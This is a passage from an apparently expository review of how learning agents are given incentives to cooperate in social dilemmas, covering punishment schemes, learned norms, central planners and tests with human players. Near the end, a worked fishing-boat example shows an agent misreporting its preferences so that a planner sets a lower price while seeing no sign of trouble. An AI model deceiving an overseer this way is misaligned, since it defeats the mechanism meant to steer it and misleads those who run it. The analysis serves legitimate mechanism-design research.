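
The cities differed mostly in how often people punished players who had contributed as much as the punisher or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. In some cities it was rare, and in others people punished high contributors as harshly as free-riders. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

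Revenge is a plausible motive for antisocial punishment, since players did more of it after being punished in the previous round. They did not learn who had punished them, but a free-rider could guess that it was one of the high contributors. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with weaker rule of law and weaker norms against cheating on taxes and fares, though these correlations do not establish the cause.

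In the Prisoner's Dilemma, punishment encourages cooperation only if it falls more heavily on defectors than on cooperators. If an agent expects to lose F when it defects and G when it cooperates, its slope for cooperating is −1 + F − G. When F and G are equal, even heavy punishment leaves the incentive to defect unchanged. Agents that learn to punish therefore need both a motive to punish and a reason to target defectors.

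### Tagging rivals to get more apples

The agents in Perolat and colleagues' common-pool game learned from the environment reward alone to tag one another out of play with a beam. A hit brings neither agent any direct reward or penalty, but aiming takes time the tagger could spend eating. The agents stopped using the beam while apples were plentiful. Once the stock began to collapse, they discovered that removing a rival left more apples for themselves, and gradually began tagging even when apples were less scarce. The groups harvested much less sustainably when Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam.

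The tagger eats the apples that its rival would have taken, so second-order free-riding is not an obstacle here. But the tagger benefits whether the rival was stripping a patch bare or harvesting it carefully, so the beam does not work as a sanction on overharvesting. Leibo and colleagues classed the use of a similar beam in Gathering as defection.

Agents can also use the beam to turn a shared resource into a private one. When Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents tag others, that agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably there. The other agents depleted the rest of the map and ate less than it did. An agent with its own territory has good reason to leave some apples, since nobody else will take them.

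When all the agents could tag, walls with a single entrance made territories easier to defend and returns more unequal. The first agent to learn to defend a territory lost its advantage over time on a map where the walled regions were equally rich, but the others never caught up on a map where one region was richer.

Perolat and colleagues also compared agents that tagged with agents that did not. Late in training, agents earned a higher return by tagging, no matter how many others tagged, so the equilibrium was for every agent to tag. But the group would have collected the most if seven agents had not tagged, so tagging had created a second social dilemma while easing the first.

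### Letting the punisher keep the fine

Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, designed a penalty that would give agents a motive to punish. At each step, an agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and which of these actions, if either, to penalise in its partner. If the partner takes that action, it loses a fixed amount of reward and the punisher receives it. Agents lose no reward by penalising, so they have no reason to leave it to others. They still learn from their own rewards alone, but they have a motive to punish only because the designers changed the rules so that punishers can gain reward.

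In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators each get 1 and two defectors each get 0, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets −0.5. Without penalties, some pairs of learners ended up defecting. With a penalty of 2, the value that worked best, pairs consistently learned full cooperation within about 500 steps. Penalties also brought learners close to the highest possible total reward in Chicken.

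But the same profit motive gives agents a reason to penalise cooperators. Suppose both players cooperate and penalise defection. Neither collects anything, and either could earn 2 more by penalising cooperation instead. If both do so, defecting becomes better than cooperating by 2.5, because it earns 0.5 more in the game and avoids the penalty. Once players defect, penalising defection becomes profitable again, and the cycle repeats. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player cooperates half the time and penalises defection with probability 5/8.

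Schmid and colleagues found such a cycle in their analysis of the game. They suggest that learning may still settle on cooperation because the agents gradually stop exploring. The order of events probably helps too. Once agents have learned to defect, penalising defection becomes profitable, and the penalties lead them to cooperate. By the time penalising cooperators would earn more, the agents may be trying few new actions.

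The larger experiments show traces of both tendencies. Groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents played a public-goods game in which each contribution of 1 doubles in value and everyone shares the result equally. At every step, each agent could penalise one randomly chosen partner. More than 90% of agents cooperated in groups of all three sizes, and larger penalties worked better. With 64 agents, the largest penalty was 160, while contributing reduced an agent's payoff by only about 0.97 after its share of the proceeds.

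At that penalty, about 50 of the 64 agents came to cooperate and penalise defection. About 10 cooperated but penalised cooperation, and about 4 defected and penalised cooperation. From these averages, one can work out what an agent should expect per step:

| | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Lost to penalties by a cooperator | 36 |
| Lost to penalties by a defector | 127 |
| Collected by penalising defection | 10 |
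| Collected by penalising cooperation | 150 |

Cooperating is clearly better than defecting, which explains the high rate of cooperation. But most agents would earn far more by penalising cooperators. The typical agent, which cooperates and penalises defection, gains about 1 from the game and 10 from penalties but loses 36. It ends up with about -25, compared with 0 if nobody had contributed or punished. The group's total return doesn't show this loss because penalties are transfers and cancel out in the sum.

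Schmid and colleagues also mixed agents that could penalise others with agents that could not, in a group of 16. Late in training, the agents that could penalise earned more in every mix, so a self-interested owner would want its agent to have this ability. Such an owner would also want its agent to target whoever is easiest to fine, as some of the agents did. People in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment spent their own money to punish cooperators, whereas these agents punished them for profit.

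### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, instead gave agents a motive to punish whatever their group punishes. The agents share a public record of sanctions. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it zapped. A zap counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval. The researchers give the example of human drivers and self-driving cars that honk at one another, with the honks stored in a shared database. Unlike most of the methods described so far, this one doesn't require agents to reveal their rewards or policies.

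Each agent trains a classifier on this record, a neural network that takes in an image of the scene and estimates whether the group would disapprove. The agent then receives an intrinsic social reward:

- +α if it zaps an agent when the classifier's output is at least 0.5;
- −β if it zaps when the output is below 0.5;
- 0 if it does not zap.

In most experiments β was twice α. The bonus α offsets the time an agent spends on punishing, so it addresses second-order free-riding directly. The designers give agents this motive to punish but do not specify the content of the norm.

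The classifier's training can turn a slight tendency into a norm. Vinitsky and colleagues gave zaps and non-zaps equal total weight in training, although zaps are much rarer. The classifier's output therefore passes 0.5 wherever agents zap more often than average, even if they rarely zap. Suppose agents zap at 2% of all opportunities, but at 3% when the other agent is grey. The classifier learns that grey agents are punishable, every agent starts to earn a bonus for zapping them, and the new zaps strengthen the pattern in the record.

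In both test games, an agent's colour shows what it has recently done, and grey usually means it has been eating without working. A first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts freezes it for another 25 steps and takes away 10 points.

One game was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning one kind. In the other, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half prefer green. The agents have to share the work and agree on which work to do.

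Groups with the classifier and the added reward earned more in both games than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalties from zaps. They also concentrated more on a single berry or kind of pollution. The number of zaps stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Cleanup, so the groups did not earn more by zapping less. In Allelopathic Harvest, Vinitsky and colleagues found that the added reward made agents more likely to be zapped if they were grey or planted a colour other than the dominant one.

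Three further tests in Cleanup show what the method depends on:

1. Vinitsky and colleagues normally froze the classifier partway through training. When they let it keep learning, the group's return rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once nobody free-rides, the record has no examples of it, and the classifier forgets that the group punishes it. LIO's payments drifted in a similar way after the cleaner stopped making mistakes.
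2. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record.
3. Making the bonus and the penalty equal, at 0.9 each, reduced the return slightly.

People may learn enforcement norms in a similar way. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) explores whether people who watch others punish some violations can apply the same principles to new ones.

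A self-interested owner would do better to leave this reward out of their agent and let other agents spend time zapping free-riders. The same is true of other built-in social rewards, including the envy that led Hughes and colleagues' agents to fine overharvesters.

### Useless and harmful rules

Vinitsky and colleagues' method does not favour good norms over bad ones. If agents happen to plant blue berries early in training and zap those that don't, the classifier learns to label not planting blue as punishable. Some groups settled on blue even though every agent would have preferred red or green.

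A bad norm can still be better than none. If each plant's growth rate is proportional to its colour's share of the field, a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as a field split equally among three. With the mixed field's output set at 1 and the work of planting ignored, the average value to an agent is 4/3 for the mixed field, 3 for all blue and 4.5 for all red. The blue norm therefore more than doubles what the agents get, but punishing anyone who plants another colour also keeps them from reaching the more valuable all-red field.

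Vinitsky and colleagues accept that some games might lead their agents only to harmful or deeply unfair norms, which they regard as realistic in a model of human societies. A designer who wants a system to work well therefore can't treat stable enforcement as evidence that a norm is worth enforcing.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) argue that even a pointless rule may have an indirect benefit. Groups of eight agents collect 24 types of berry, and each berry is worth 4 points. One type is poisonous. 100 steps after an agent eats it, every berry that agent eats becomes worth only 1 point, and the delay makes it very hard to learn which type is responsible.

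Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both that berry and a harmless one. An agent that breaks a taboo appears to the others in a different colour. An agent that fires the punishing beam loses 20 points, and its target loses 35. If the target has broken a taboo, the punisher receives those 35 points, for a net gain of 15. If the target is innocent, the punisher receives nothing. This removes the motive to fine cooperators that Schmid and colleagues' rule creates, but only because the game itself identifies the offenders. Köster and colleagues compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official declared the law and private individuals enforced it.

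Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with one taboo first became better at punishing offenders and then learned to avoid the forbidden berry. Groups that also had the pointless taboo ate even less poison. Later in training, they also ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with one taboo, although twice as many types were forbidden. Some groups with one taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while groups with two did not.

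Köster and colleagues attribute the advantage of a second taboo to practice. The extra taboo produces more offenders early on, so agents get more chances to learn to recognise and punish them, and offenders get more experience of punishment. Since both taboos require the same skills, practice with the harmless berry carries over to the poisonous one. The advantage tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, with more types of berry or a longer delay, but it did not grow steadily with either.

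The benefit to the group was limited. Each justified punishment reduces the group's total by 20 points, and the second taboo raised the collective return only in the middle stages of learning. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), the published version of the work, claims more broadly that the second taboo improves overall returns.

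The game is also not a social dilemma in the sense used here, because poison harms only the agent that eats it and berries grow back too quickly for agents to compete much over them. The taboo helps agents that don't know the berry is poisonous, whereas a free-rider may know that it is harming others. The benefit of practice could well extend to rules against free-riding, since punishing free-riders takes the same skills, but this experiment does not test that. Practice would also make agents better at enforcing a harmful rule. It helped in Köster and colleagues' game because the designers had made the poisonous berry taboo.

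## Can a central planner learn the right incentives?

Agents that punish whatever their group punishes can enforce a harmful rule as firmly as a useful one. A central planner can avoid this by setting the incentives itself and adjusting them according to how well the group does.

The planner's problem has two levels. On the lower level, each agent learns from its environment reward plus whatever the planner adds or takes away. On the upper level, the planner chooses incentives to maximize the group's welfare after the agents have adapted to them. Welfare usually means the collective return, excluding the planner's payments, so incentives can raise it only by changing what the agents learn to do.

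### Taxing the harm

Economists call a charge equal to the harm that an action does to others a corrective tax. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, defecting costs the partner 2. With a tax of 2 on defection, an agent's payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | −3 |
| **Defect** | −2 | −4 |

With the tax, cooperating raises an agent's payoff by 1 in both columns, the same amount it adds to the pair's total before tax.

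A smaller tax would also work, since any tax above 1 removes the temptation to defect. But to find the smallest tax that works, the planner must know what each agent gains by defecting, which may be private information. To set the corrective tax, it needs to know only the harm that defecting does. The corrective tax also allows defections that gain the agent more than its partner loses. If defecting in one case gains an agent 3 while its partner still loses 2, the pair is better off by 1. The agent will defect under a tax of 2 but not under a tax of 4.

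In a game like Cleanup, where the harm changes from moment to moment, the planner has to learn which incentives work.

### Looking one update ahead

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, note that good incentives always exist, since a planner with unlimited funds could pay each agent the sum of everyone else's rewards. But ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble finding them because the benefit of a payment comes only after the recipients have updated their policies. It seldom teaches agents to pay one another for the same reason.

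Baumann and colleagues' planner instead predicts the agents' next update. It assumes that agent i changes its policy parameters θᵢ by

Δθᵢ = ηᵢ ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ)

where ηᵢ is the agent's learning rate, Vᵢ its expected environment return and Vᵢᵖ the return it expects from the planner. The planner then adjusts its own parameters to increase V, the sum of the agents' environment returns, as it will be after these updates. If the updates are small, its gradient is

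Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

This has the same form as LIO's gradient, with the group's return in place of the giver's. The factor in brackets describes how the incentives change the direction of agent i's learning, and the last factor describes how that agent's policy affects the group.

Suppose the planner can set only the tax on defection, t. An agent that cooperates with probability p expects to pay t(1 − p), so raising t by 1 increases the slope of its expected reward with respect to p by 1. The slope of the group's reward with respect to p is also 1, so each agent contributes η × 1 × 1 to the planner's gradient. The planner therefore raises the tax at every step, and the agents begin to learn cooperation once the tax exceeds 1.

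Each of Baumann and colleagues' agents adjusts one parameter that can take any value, and a formula converts it into the probability p. This multiplies both factors in the gradient by p(1 − p). The product of the two multipliers is about 0.035 at p = 0.25 and about 360 times smaller at p = 0.01. A planner that follows this gradient therefore gets a much weaker signal once the agents have settled into defection.

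### The cheapest incentive changes over time

Baumann and colleagues also subtract 0.0002 times the overall size of the expected payments from the planner's objective. Penalties increase this amount just as rewards do, so the planner gains nothing by collecting them.

The cost term affects which incentives the planner chooses. A reward for cooperating and an equal penalty for defecting change an agent's slope by the same amount. But if agents cooperate 25% of the time, the planner would have to give the reward in 25% of cases and impose the penalty in 75%, so the reward would add a third as much to the cost term. If agents cooperate 99% of the time, the penalty would add only 1/99 as much as the reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the planner first rewarded cooperation. After the agents had learned to cooperate, it stopped rewarding them and relied on penalties for defection, which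 it seldom had to impose.

### Switching the planner off

Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on pairs of agents in three one-round games. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 3 and mutual defection gave each 1. A lone defector and a lone cooperator received 4 and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 3.5 and 2 in Chicken, and 2 and 0 in Stag Hunt. The agents started out cooperating with probability 0.25, and the planner could add or subtract at most 3. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers switched the planner off and let the agents learn for another 4,000. The table shows the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs, with the pair's expected total in brackets:

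| | No planner | With planner | After switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% (2.02) | 98.7% (5.98) | 0.48% (2.60) |
| Chicken | 3.7% (5.44) | 99.0% (6.00) | 53.8% (5.73) |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% (2.00) | 99.1% (5.96) | 99.6% (5.99) |

Cooperation reliably survived only in Stag Hunt. As in the earlier version of that game, agents learn to cooperate without help once both cooperate more than half the time, so the planner only had to get them past that point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting becomes the better choice again as soon as the penalty disappears. Results in Chicken varied widely between runs. The planner had less room to help in that game, because one agent usually gives way without it and the pair already earns 5.44 out of a possible 6.

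A planner can therefore be temporary if mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium without it. Otherwise it has to stay, although it may rarely need to act.

These results depend on a planner that knows a great deal. It used the agents' actual policy parameters and exact expected returns. Baumann and colleagues also tried estimating the returns from sampled play, and separately tried a planner that could only move reward from one agent to the other:

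| | Unrestricted, exact returns | Redistribution only | Estimated returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 98.7% | 91.4% | 61.3% |
| Chicken | 99.0% | 98.9% | 52.2% |
| Stag Hunt | 99.1% | 69.2% | 96.0% |

With estimated returns, cooperation fell sharply in two of the games and required much larger incentives in all three. In Stag Hunt, the incentives averaged 4.89 per round, compared with 0.45 with exact returns, and exceeded the 4 points that full cooperation adds to the pair's total.

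The Stag Hunt result for redistribution, with its standard deviation of 45.3 points, is what seven successful runs and three failed ones would produce. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best intervention in this game is to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, which redistribution cannot do. But redistribution is sufficient in principle, because if a lone defector must give its partner more than 1, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the partner does. The learning process probably caused the failures. In this version of Stag Hunt, the pair's total payoff is 2 whether one agent cooperates or neither does, so as the agents drift towards defection, the planner's estimate of the benefit of more cooperation shrinks towards zero.

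### From matrix games to Cleanup

In 2022, Yang and colleagues extended this approach to games that take many steps, in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. A meta-gradient is a gradient that runs through another learner's update, as in LIO. In *IQ-Flow* (2023), Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure describe the method, called ID, as the central-planner counterpart of LIO. They tested it in a five-player Escape Room in which two players have to pull the lever, and it reached the best possible total of 28. Yang and colleagues had also reported the best total of 45 in a ten-player game that requires five players at the lever, but Guresti and colleagues could not reproduce this. In their implementation, ID did about as badly as having no planner.

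A planner can also influence agents' choices indirectly, by taxing their income. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues simulated an economy whose agents collect resources, trade them and earn coins by building houses. According to Guresti and colleagues, a planner in this economy learns to set taxes that improve the trade-off between equality and productivity. Yang and colleagues also applied ID to this problem.

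ID and the planner from Baumann and colleagues both need to predict how the agents will update their policies. If the agents belong to different owners, their parameters and even the kind of algorithm they use may be hidden from the planner. Baumann and colleagues proposed estimating hidden parameters from observed actions but did not test this.

IQ-Flow is designed to work without this knowledge. It changes the rewards so that an agent pursuing only its own interest will cooperate, however it learns. The planner stores the agents' experience and uses it to estimate what each action is worth to the group and what it is worth to the agent once incentives are included, with the other agents' actions held fixed. If the same action is best by both estimates, there is no dilemma and the planner leaves the incentive alone. If the best actions differ, it changes the incentive to make the action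 that is best for the group more valuable to the agent.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, while the pair's total is −2 if the agent cooperates and −3 if it defects. IQ-Flow's planner would increase the incentive for cooperating until it exceeded 1, the agent's gain from defecting, and then stop. IQ-Flow therefore aims to remove the temptation to defect, while a corrective tax would charge the agent for the whole harm to its partner, which is 2.

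In longer games, an incentive also changes the value of actions that lead up to the rewarded one. To account for this, IQ-Flow simulates how its own value estimates would change if it retrained them with slightly different incentives. It still calculates a meta-gradient, but it differentiates through its own update, so it doesn't have to guess about the agents. However, it needs a record of every agent's observations, actions and environment rewards. The agents' owners may not want to share this record, and the planner would have to trust that it is accurate.

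Guresti and colleagues found that IQ-Flow removed greed and fear from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. It also reached the best total reward in both versions of Escape Room. In the two-agent Cleanup used to test LIO, IQ-Flow's good runs matched agents trained on a shared reward, and ID came close. Both planners rewarded the cleaner similarly, but ID also rewarded the harvester, which needed no incentive.

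Late in training, however, performance in Cleanup became erratic because the agents' policies had drifted too far from the planner's estimates. Guresti and colleagues stabilised it by restarting the agents' learning from scratch every 1,000 episodes. Outside a simulation, a planner dealing with other people's agents could not do this.

They also froze a trained planner and gave it new agents, which learned much faster and reached a higher return than agents with a shared reward. This suggests that a planner could be trained in advance. Frozen LIO incentive functions, by contrast, did not reliably keep their agents cooperating. However, the evidence comes from the reduced Cleanup, which Gemp and colleagues' results showed is a weak test of incentives.

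### Adjusting prices without predicting the response

A planner can also avoid modelling the agents by raising the price of an action for as long as more of it harms the group. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that this works in a certain class of games. A hypergradient is the full derivative of the planner's objective with respect to the incentives, here the prices, and it includes how the agents' equilibrium shifts as the incentives change. The paper's rule omits this shift and changes the prices in proportion to the slope of the social cost alone.

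Suppose a fishing boat would ideally catch 4 tonnes and bears a cost of ½(x − 4)² for catching x instead. The planner wants it to catch 2 and counts a social cost of ½(x − 2)². If the planner charges p per tonne, the boat's best catch is 4 − p. At a price of 0 it catches 4, and the slope of the social cost is 4 − 2 = 2. If the planner adds half the slope to the price at each step, the following happens:

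| Step | Price | Catch | Slope of social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

The price approaches 2 and the catch approaches the target, although the planner never learns that the boat wanted 4 tonnes.

With many agents, a higher price for one also changes what the others do. Vasileiou and colleagues show that the rule still lowers the social cost if the game is strongly monotone, which roughly means that an agent's marginal cost responds more to its own action than to everyone else's. The planner can adjust prices while the agents are still learning, as long as its steps become small compared with theirs. The agents can use any learning rule that would converge to the equilibrium under fixed prices, which is a much weaker condition than requiring a particular update.

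The restriction to strongly monotone games excludes the standard dilemmas. Stag Hunt has two stable outcomes, whereas the proof requires one for every set of prices. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, agents switch abruptly from always defecting to always cooperating when the tax passes 1. The rule would eventually push the tax past 1 and then keep raising it, because the group's slope is still 1 when everybody cooperates. The planner also has to know in advance a region of workable prices that contains the right one. Vasileiou and colleagues' numerical examples are small, with five players in one game and two in the other, and both satisfy the conditions by construction.

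### Learning what the agents want

A planner can also estimate the agents' preferences and calculate the right prices from them. If it knows that the boat's marginal cost has the form ax − b, it can find a and b from two observations. If the boat catches 4 at a price of 0 and 3 at a price of 1, then a = 1 and b = 4, so the boat will catch 2 at a price of 2.

Real observations are noisy, and every experimental price moves the agents away from the planner's target. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) therefore have the planner switch between two modes. When it has too little information, it sets random prices and updates its estimates. Otherwise, it sets the price calculated from its current estimate. They define regret as the squared distance between the agents' actions and the target, summed over all rounds. They prove that, with the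 best setting, regret after t rounds grows no faster than t^(2/3) log t, so the average per round tends to zero. The bound on this average can fall slowly, however, and at round 1,000,000 it is still about a fifth of its value at round 1,000.

In this model, an agent's cost depends only on its own action and the price it faces. That fits a planner that wants households to use less electricity at peak times. But social dilemmas are hard because each agent's best action can depend on what the others do, and the model leaves this out.

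*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes these interactions. The agents act on a shared state that changes over time, such as pollution that crosses borders, and have quadratic costs with unknown weights. At the start of each season, the planner announces payments that depend on the state and on each agent's actions. The agents play the resulting equilibrium, and the planner updates its estimates from a noisy record of the season. To learn more, the planner adds random variations to the payments and makes these variations smaller over time.

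Zhang and colleagues prove that both the average excess social cost and the planner's average surplus or deficit tend to zero. The second result addresses the objection that planners hand out rewards that nobody funds. If preferences are known, the planner can choose payments that lead to the best outcome and sum to exactly zero over a season.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the shared state becomes more complex. If n numbers describe the state, then with the best choice of settings, the bound on average regret after H seasons shrinks roughly as H^(−1/(2n+1)). Halving the bound takes about 8 times as many seasons when n is 1 and about two million times as many when n is 10. Actual performance may be better than the bound. The planner must also know exactly how the agents' actions change the state.

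### Agents that anticipate the planner

All three methods assume that agents respond to current prices and ignore how their behaviour will affect later ones. The fishing boat example shows what can happen when an agent does consider this effect. An honest boat ends up catching 2 tonnes at a price of 2. It pays 4 and bears a cost of 2 for catching less than it wants, for a total of 6.

Now suppose the boat acts as if its ideal catch were 3 tonnes. It catches 3 at a price of 0 and 2 at a price of 1. The planner concludes that a price of 1 is enough, and the boat again catches 2 tonnes, but its total cost is only 4. The pretence costs the boat 0.5 in each of the two test rounds and saves it 2 in every later round. If the boat pretended to want less than 2 tonnes, the planner would pay it to fish. In every case the catch is on target, so the planner has zero regret and no sign that anything is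 wrong. The price-adjustment rule fails in the same way, because it also settles on a price of 1 when the boat acts as if it wanted 3 tonnes.

Learners that consider only the current episode would discover this strategy only by accident. The learning-aware agents described earlier might find it, since they maximise their reward over a series of episodes. Economists have designed mechanisms under which agents do best by being honest, but Vasileiou and colleagues note in their work on regret that these apply to single interactions and depend strongly on the model.

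Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have an incentive to conceal their inner workings, and they suggest building agents whose intentions are as transparent as possible. This would help if a regulator required it of everyone, but an owner acting alone would have the same reason as the boat to keep its agent opaque. People can also anticipate a planner, which is one reason to test planners on human players.

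### Choosing what to maximise

Even if the agents respond honestly, somebody has to define welfare. In Baumann and colleagues' version of Chicken, an outcome with one defector gives the two agents 3.5 and 2. The planner moves them to 3 each, which raises the total by 0.5 but leaves the former defector worse off. A planner that maximises the total counts any such increase as an improvement, even if the poorer agent loses. Zheng and colleagues' tax planner also considers equality, but then someone must decide how much productivity to give up for a given amount of equality.

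Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, use a broader measure based on how well a group withstands and recovers from shocks. In a simplified relative of Harvest, two agents share a tree with 16 apples. The researchers recorded 500 episodes of random behaviour, with a sudden loss of apples halfway through each. They compared these with episodes that had no shock, and scored them on how much each agent ate, how many apples remained, how unequal consumption was and how long agents went without food. They then learned a reward function that gives higher total reward to higher-scoring episodes, and used it to train new agents. Unlike the other planners here, this one does not adjust the incentives as the agents learn.

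Several of the learned reward functions produced high resilience scores because the agents hardly ate, so the apples survived. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues therefore chose among 27 configurations by also requiring high consumption, stable results and few episodes in which an agent ate the last apple. The configuration they selected combines the learned reward with the usual reward for eating, and relies on features of the game that they picked by hand.

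They tested it in 500 longer episodes with three shocks: a loss of apples, slower regrowth, and a period in which one agent moved at random. The agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes. They ate more and made the apples last longer than agents trained on the ordinary reward or with QMIX, a method that trains agents centrally towards a common objective. Their resilience scores were significantly higher than those of the agents with the ordinary reward, but not significantly higher than those of the QMIX agents. In a larger game with four agents, the agents ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 under the ordinary reward, but the difference in resilience was not significant.

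Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues accept that the incentives depend on the chosen measure, and see an advantage in letting practitioners define welfare for their own field. Whoever runs the planner then makes that choice without the agents' owners, who may disagree about how to weigh a steady supply of apples against a larger harvest now.

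## Do learned incentives work on people?

A planner that predicts an agent's next update needs to know the agent's learning rule, and nobody knows that rule for people. People are also too slow and expensive to practise on. Researchers therefore build simulated players first, usually in these steps:

1. They record people playing a game under simple rules.
2. They train neural networks to imitate these people, by predicting each player's next choice from what that player has seen.
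3. They train a planner by reinforcement learning on groups of simulated players.
4. They freeze the planner and test it on new people.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate human players, using records from roughly 4,000 people, then trained a planner on about 10 million games simulated with those networks. The networks retain information from earlier rounds, so they can reproduce a person who gives less after others free-ride. The planner learns from such responses without needing information about the motive behind them.

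### A rule chosen by vote

That planner's goal was to win votes. In every round, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60%. The planner then divides the fund among them, so it can only pay out what the fund contains. One player, the head player, gets 10 coins per round. The other three, the tail players, each get between 2 and 10.

Koster and colleagues compared the planner with three fixed rules. If the players start with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute everything, the fund holds 25.6 coins, which the rules divide as follows:

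| | Head player | Each tail player |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict egalitarian** (equal shares) | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| **Libertarian** (1.6 times one's own contribution) | 16 | 3.2 |
| **Liberal egalitarian** (in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed) | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The two egalitarian rules differ when players contribute less than they could. Under the strict rule, a player who contributes nothing still gets a quarter of the fund, and contributions fell over time. Under the liberal rule, that player gets nothing, and tail players with few coins quickly learned to contribute. But the head player in this example puts in 10 coins and gets 6.4 back, and head players' contributions did not rise. The libertarian rule makes contributing profitable for everyone but preserves the initial inequality.

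Each group played ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, then voted on which to use for four more rounds. A rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% of 1,744 |
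| Planner trained on self-interested players | 57.2% of 736 |
| Human referees | 62.4% of 244 |

The learned rule was mostly liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It therefore compensated for unequal starting positions and penalised free-riding. Its lead over the plain liberal egalitarian rule was narrow, and under the most unequal endowments it won 47.4% of the votes, which is not reliably different from an even split.

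The contest with the second planner tested whether it matters that the simulated players imitate people. This planner had practised on simulated players that maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, it paid mainly the tail players, who had three of the four votes. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and everybody earned less. With equal endowments, the two planners were equally popular. Another approach can also transfer to people. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the same researchers, describes a planner that practised on simulated players that kept adapting to it, and then succeeded with real groups in a comparable game.

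The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They were more reluctant than the planner to give head players low payouts, and they gave tail players too little for generous contributions. They had very little practice compared with the planner's 10 million games, although they also had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment.

### Rationing a shared pool

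In the voting game, one round's contributions don't affect how much there is to share in the next. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which the resource can run out. Four players depend on a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the planner offers each player part of the pool. The player keeps any amount of the offer and returns the rest, which grows by 40% before it rejoins the pool. The planner's goal is to maximise the surplus, the total that players keep over 40 rounds.

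If the planner hands out the whole pool every round, the players can sustain the pool by returning about 71% (1/1.4) of what they receive. When the pool is full, each player receives 50 units and keeps about 14. A player that keeps all 50 gains about 36 more units that round, at the group's expense.

The fixed rules in this game offer player i

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/Σⱼcⱼ

where R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what the player returned in the previous round, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w = 1, everyone gets an equal share. Returning one unit then adds 1.4 to a pool below its maximum, but only 0.35 of this reaches the same player in the next round. With w = 0, offers are proportional to past returns. As long as the pool is below its maximum, a player's next offer is then exactly 1.4 times what it returned, so the shared pool works like four private accounts. But a player that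 returns nothing even once gets no further offers, and so never has anything to return.

In the first experiment, 640 people in 160 groups played under equal shares, proportional shares, an even mixture of the two (w = 0.5) or the learned planner. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and 0 means all four players kept the same amount.

| | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Gini coefficient |
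|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5%, all with four active players | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30%, all with four active players | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60%, none with four active players | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65%, just over half of them with four active players | Just over 0.2 |

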